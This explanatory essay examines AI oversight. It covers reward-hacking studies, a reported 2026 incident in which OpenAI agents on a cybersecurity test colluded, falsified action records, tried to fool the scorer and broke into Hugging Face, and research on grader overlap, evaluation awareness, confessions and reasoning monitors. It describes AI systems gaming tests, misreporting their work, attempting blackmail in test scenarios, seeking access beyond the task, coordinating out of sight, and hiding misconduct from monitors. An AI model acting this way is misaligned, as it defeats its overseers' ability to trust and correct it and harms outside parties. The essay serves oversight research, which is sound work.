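In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious gaming, starting with flattery of a user's political views. Then they put it in a setting where it could rewrite the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model with only ordinary training in helpfulness never did so in 100,000 trials. The experiment showed that escalation can happen, but it doesn't establish that escalation is usual,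 because the rewriting was rare and the researchers had arranged the tasks to lead from one step to the next.

The following year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, as Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail and only cheating would pass. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training.

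The researchers then tested the models in situations that had nothing to do with programming. In one, the model learned that its operators would soon install a system to detect misconduct, and it had information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In another, it could frame a colleague and gain a larger role. The average rate of misconduct across these and other tests rose as cheating increased during training, but it did not rise in models that never learned to cheat. The situations were fictional and the average mixes several kinds of misconduct, but the result is close to direct evidence that gaming a measure can lead a model to act against its overseers.

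Cheating did not spread this way when the training instructions said it was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but on the other tests they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Permission may have stopped training from linking cheating with bad behaviour in general. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from this remedy, so it may not work elsewhere.

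Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. When questioned, the model approved of reward hacking, and it defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other models. An overseer who relied on the model's stated views would have expected it to behave better.

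### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, use one particular flaw to break into a program, and bring back a piece of data as proof. Instead, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

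Many of the agents had been given tasks that nobody could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right proof for any task without doing the task. They could have just submitted the proof, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had got it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. This was a reasonable guess, because the public version of the test includes such a check, as a commenter pointed out in a discussion of METR's findings on the forum LessWrong. The agents therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

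METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, based on the reasoning they wrote as they worked. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer's code, information about the scorer, or access to it. It classified most as also hoping to find solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

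The agents also falsified evidence. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, the record shows an agent doing one thing when it had done another. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the week METR studied.

On the four-step scale, the agents first looked for a way to pass without doing the work, then altered the evidence, and then tried to reach the third step by tampering with the scorer. Tampering with a program doesn't require anyone's cooperation, as winning over an inspector does. The agents' mistake about the scorer also shows how a stricter check can make escalation more likely. If they had expected no check, they could have submitted the false proof and stopped at the first step.

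Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to get into systems outside the task became more common over the training runs that led to the main model involved. Both had sometimes earned a reward.

### Pursuit of the task, or of power?

OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier. She emphasises the number of agents, their cooperation and the ambition of their projects. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company and gradually take over its work.

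Several facts favour the narrower explanation. The agents that took part mostly had impossible tasks, and the longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join in. They tried to deceive the scorer far more than they tried to deceive people. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ended soon afterwards.

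On the other hand, 66 of the 100 agents in METR's sample showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not do. But many of these agents had concluded the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents when they had a tool for it, and it thinks this habit spread to situations where they had no such tool.

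The explanation based on the task fits these facts better, but it isn't very reassuring, since Hugging Face suffered the same break-in under either explanation. Extra access also helps with almost any difficult task, so a persistent agent may seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents only wanted to pass, removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding improvised access should help a lot. If they wanted access for its own sake, they would keep seeking it after their scores were final. Evaluators could test this by telling agents that their scores can no longer change and watching what they do next. METR's investigation can't settle the question because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover what the agents might have done in other circumstances.

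### Keeping the training signal apart from the test

When a developer trains a model on a score, a high score may mean that the model behaves well, or only that training has fitted it to the test. The remedy, as with leaked benchmark questions, is to judge the model on something not used in its training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials in three fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

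Training on scenarios like these did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, although results on these scenarios alone suggested that the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training on conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma matched the improvement on the original scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a separate audit.

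The same problem arises with a model's visible reasoning, the text that many models write before they act. Overseers can read it for signs of cheating, and a developer may be tempted to penalise those signs during training. Baker and colleagues tested such a penalty in 2025. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), it reduced misconduct somewhat but could also lead a model to continue the misconduct without mentioning it.

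Much depends on what else the training rewards. If a developer rewards success and penalises any mention of cheating, a model that cheats without mentioning it scores highest. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that rewarding clear reasoning by itself creates no such conflict.

However, keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites research in which training that judged only a model's output still made its reasoning less open. The change carried over to other tasks.

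The Hugging Face transcripts give some reason to protect the reasoning anyway. The agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions but made no apparent attempt to falsify their reasoning, where they discussed their cheating openly. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on this text. If so, avoiding that training preserved the investigators' best evidence.

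Keeping audits separate from training has a drawback, because a developer that finds a fault naturally wants to train it away. Once the developer has trained on an audit, it needs a new one.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

People can't read everything that AI models produce, so developers increasingly use other models as graders. Adding or replacing graders is the closest equivalent to rotating auditors, but it helps only if the graders make different mistakes.

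Suppose each of three graders misses 20% of cheating. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same case only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all overlook the same cases, together they still miss 20%, and the second and third graders increase confidence in the result without catching any more cheating.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers started from a measure that removes this effect:

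similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 91%, they are 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it puts on each option.

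They then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, since good judges tend to resemble good models, but a weaker link remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

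More capable models also made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion and found that models from the same developer shared more errors. Both studies used exam-style questions and older models, so they don't measure how often today's graders would miss the same misconduct.

In the more recent Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too worrying. The investigators found no sign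 of deliberate lying but were not confident they would have noticed it.

This looks much like the shared outlook that Kwak calls cultural capture, but replacing the reviewer with a fresh copy of the same model would not fix it. The new copy has no memory of earlier dealings, so it can't have grown close to anyone, but it has the same blind spots.

Graders from different developers should help more, and so should people who read a random sample of cases themselves. An evaluator can also test several graders on transcripts with known misconduct and choose the combination whose mistakes overlap least.

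### Tests that a model can recognise

A model is harder to surprise, because it may recognise a test from its content even if nobody has announced one. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can make a model behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use, asking them to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 746 transcripts and 12 models. It scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

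These scores measure what models can do when asked, but not how often they notice a test unprompted or whether they then change their behaviour. Part of the skill may also be sensitivity to style, because transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, whichever company had made it.

Developers have seen models mention tests without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge an advanced model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

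A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may behave well because it detects the test, as the restaurant owner does on inspection day, or badly because it treats the situation as a game in which nobody can get hurt.

Overseers can examine real use, where there is no test for the system to recognise. But serious misconduct may be so rare that a sample misses it. If it happens in one conversation in 100,000, an overseer has to read about 300,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Users may not want anyone to read their conversations, and by the time the overseer finds a problem, the harm has already happened. A test, by contrast, can create a rare situation deliberately and safely.

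Evaluators can combine the two by taking a real conversation, removing the last few replies and having the model under test write new ones. The result looks more natural than an invented scenario, but the disguise is imperfect. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages and found that the original model's style still affected the judges.

After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This suggests that the original test was weak evidence of how the model would treat ChatGPT's users, though the follow-up measurement was also made in a test. Because the break-in happened without ChatGPT's protections, a company also needs to examine how its models behave in training and internal research.

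### Confessions and informers

In 2025 OpenAI tried rewarding models for reporting themselves. After completing a task, the model writes a confession stating whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that training rewards the confession only for honesty and never penalizes the model for an admission. The method's developers compare it to an "anonymous tip line" (quoted in Willison 2026), except that the model keeps whatever it gained by misbehaving.

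Rewarding a model for confessing can reveal cheating without deterring it. Suppose a model earns 10 points for passing a task and 2 for reporting honestly whether it cheated. If it cheats to pass, it gets 12 points for admitting it and 10 for denying it, so it has a reason to confess. But it also has a reason to cheat, because failing without cheating and saying so earns only 2.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found an average probability of 4.4% that a model broke its instructions and then did not confess. This appears to be a share of all trials, not just those with misbehaviour. If models misbehaved in a fifth of trials, for example, they would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

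The method depends on the developer not using confessions to lower the score for the original task, because training would then favour silence again. It also needs a grader that can tell an honest confession from a false one, and models may learn to fool that grader too.

A model could also report other models, as an employee might report a colleague. None of the agents in the Hugging Face transcripts did this. METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person. Some wrote that alerting someone wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

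A few agents did show restraint. One refused to take part after recognising the attack as malicious. Another objected to a plan to email a real researcher to ask for access to data, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. The objector's restraint was selective, since it had itself found the login details that the attack began with.

Developers could give every agent a simple way to alert a person. Even if one run in 1,000 raised a false alarm, 20,000 agents running once each would give staff only about 20 false alarms to investigate. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were working on ExploitGym and leaving each other messages, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

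### Which terms of the inequality have a counterpart?

In the first section's inequality, s + pF ≥ kD, a supervisor reports honestly if the reward for honesty and the risk of punishment together outweigh the favour on offer. Most of the terms have some equivalent when the supervisor is an AI model.

| Term | For a human supervisor | For an AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| s, the reward for an honest report | Pay or promotion | A separate training reward for honesty |
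| p, the chance of discovery | Backchecks and whistleblowers | Other graders, repeated runs, and inspection of reasoning and internals |
| F, the penalty | Fines, dismissal or a ruined career | No clear counterpart |
| k, the share of the gain that can reach the supervisor as a favour | Cash, meals or a future job | No payment, but two copies may favour the same outcome |
| D, the gain from concealment | Profit or a good grade | A higher score for the model under review |

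Penalties are the most doubtful safeguard. OpenAI deactivated the main model in the attack and restricted access to it, but there is no evidence that the prospect would deter another model. A low score in training changes a model directly rather than acting as a threat that the model weighs beforehand. Models also have no obvious equivalent of a career. Agents looking for volunteers for risky experiments sought out those whose runs were nearly over, because they had the least to lose. Courts and regulators can still penalise the company that runs the models.

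The term k may be higher than it looks, because a model whose training has made it favour the success of similar models may protect them without getting anything in return. Rules against gifts and side jobs can't prevent this, since the protection doesn't depend on a reward. Helping peers or the group was a motive for 21 of the 100 agents in METR's sample.

### What overseers can do only to an AI

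An evaluator can put exact copies of an AI model in the same situation as often as the budget allows, which makes rare misbehaviour easier to catch. The evaluator can also change a single detail, such as a sentence suggesting that nobody is watching, and see whether the rate of misconduct changes. An auditor can't rerun a financial quarter with the same finance chief. Testing the effect of a change on people takes an experiment on hundreds of different villages or factories, and it still can't show what any one of them would have done otherwise.

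Overseers can also examine a model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation awareness in six openly available models. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user with its activity on prompts that mentioned an evaluator, and used the difference to classify other prompts. At the best point inside each model, this method distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Yet a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written responses.

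Looking inside a model can therefore reveal something its words leave out. The method is still crude, because the tests and real conversations also differed in subject and style, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. But when the researchers strengthened the signal in some of the models, those models mentioned tests more often, which suggests that the signal somewhat influences what they write.

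Copies also create risks. Unlike a fault in one accountant, which affects her clients, a fault in a model appears everywhere the model runs. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also seemed to understand each other's cryptic messages with very little context. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models.

These advantages also depend on access. METR could read what the main model had written but couldn't rerun the model to test why it had acted as it did, because OpenAI had already shut it down.
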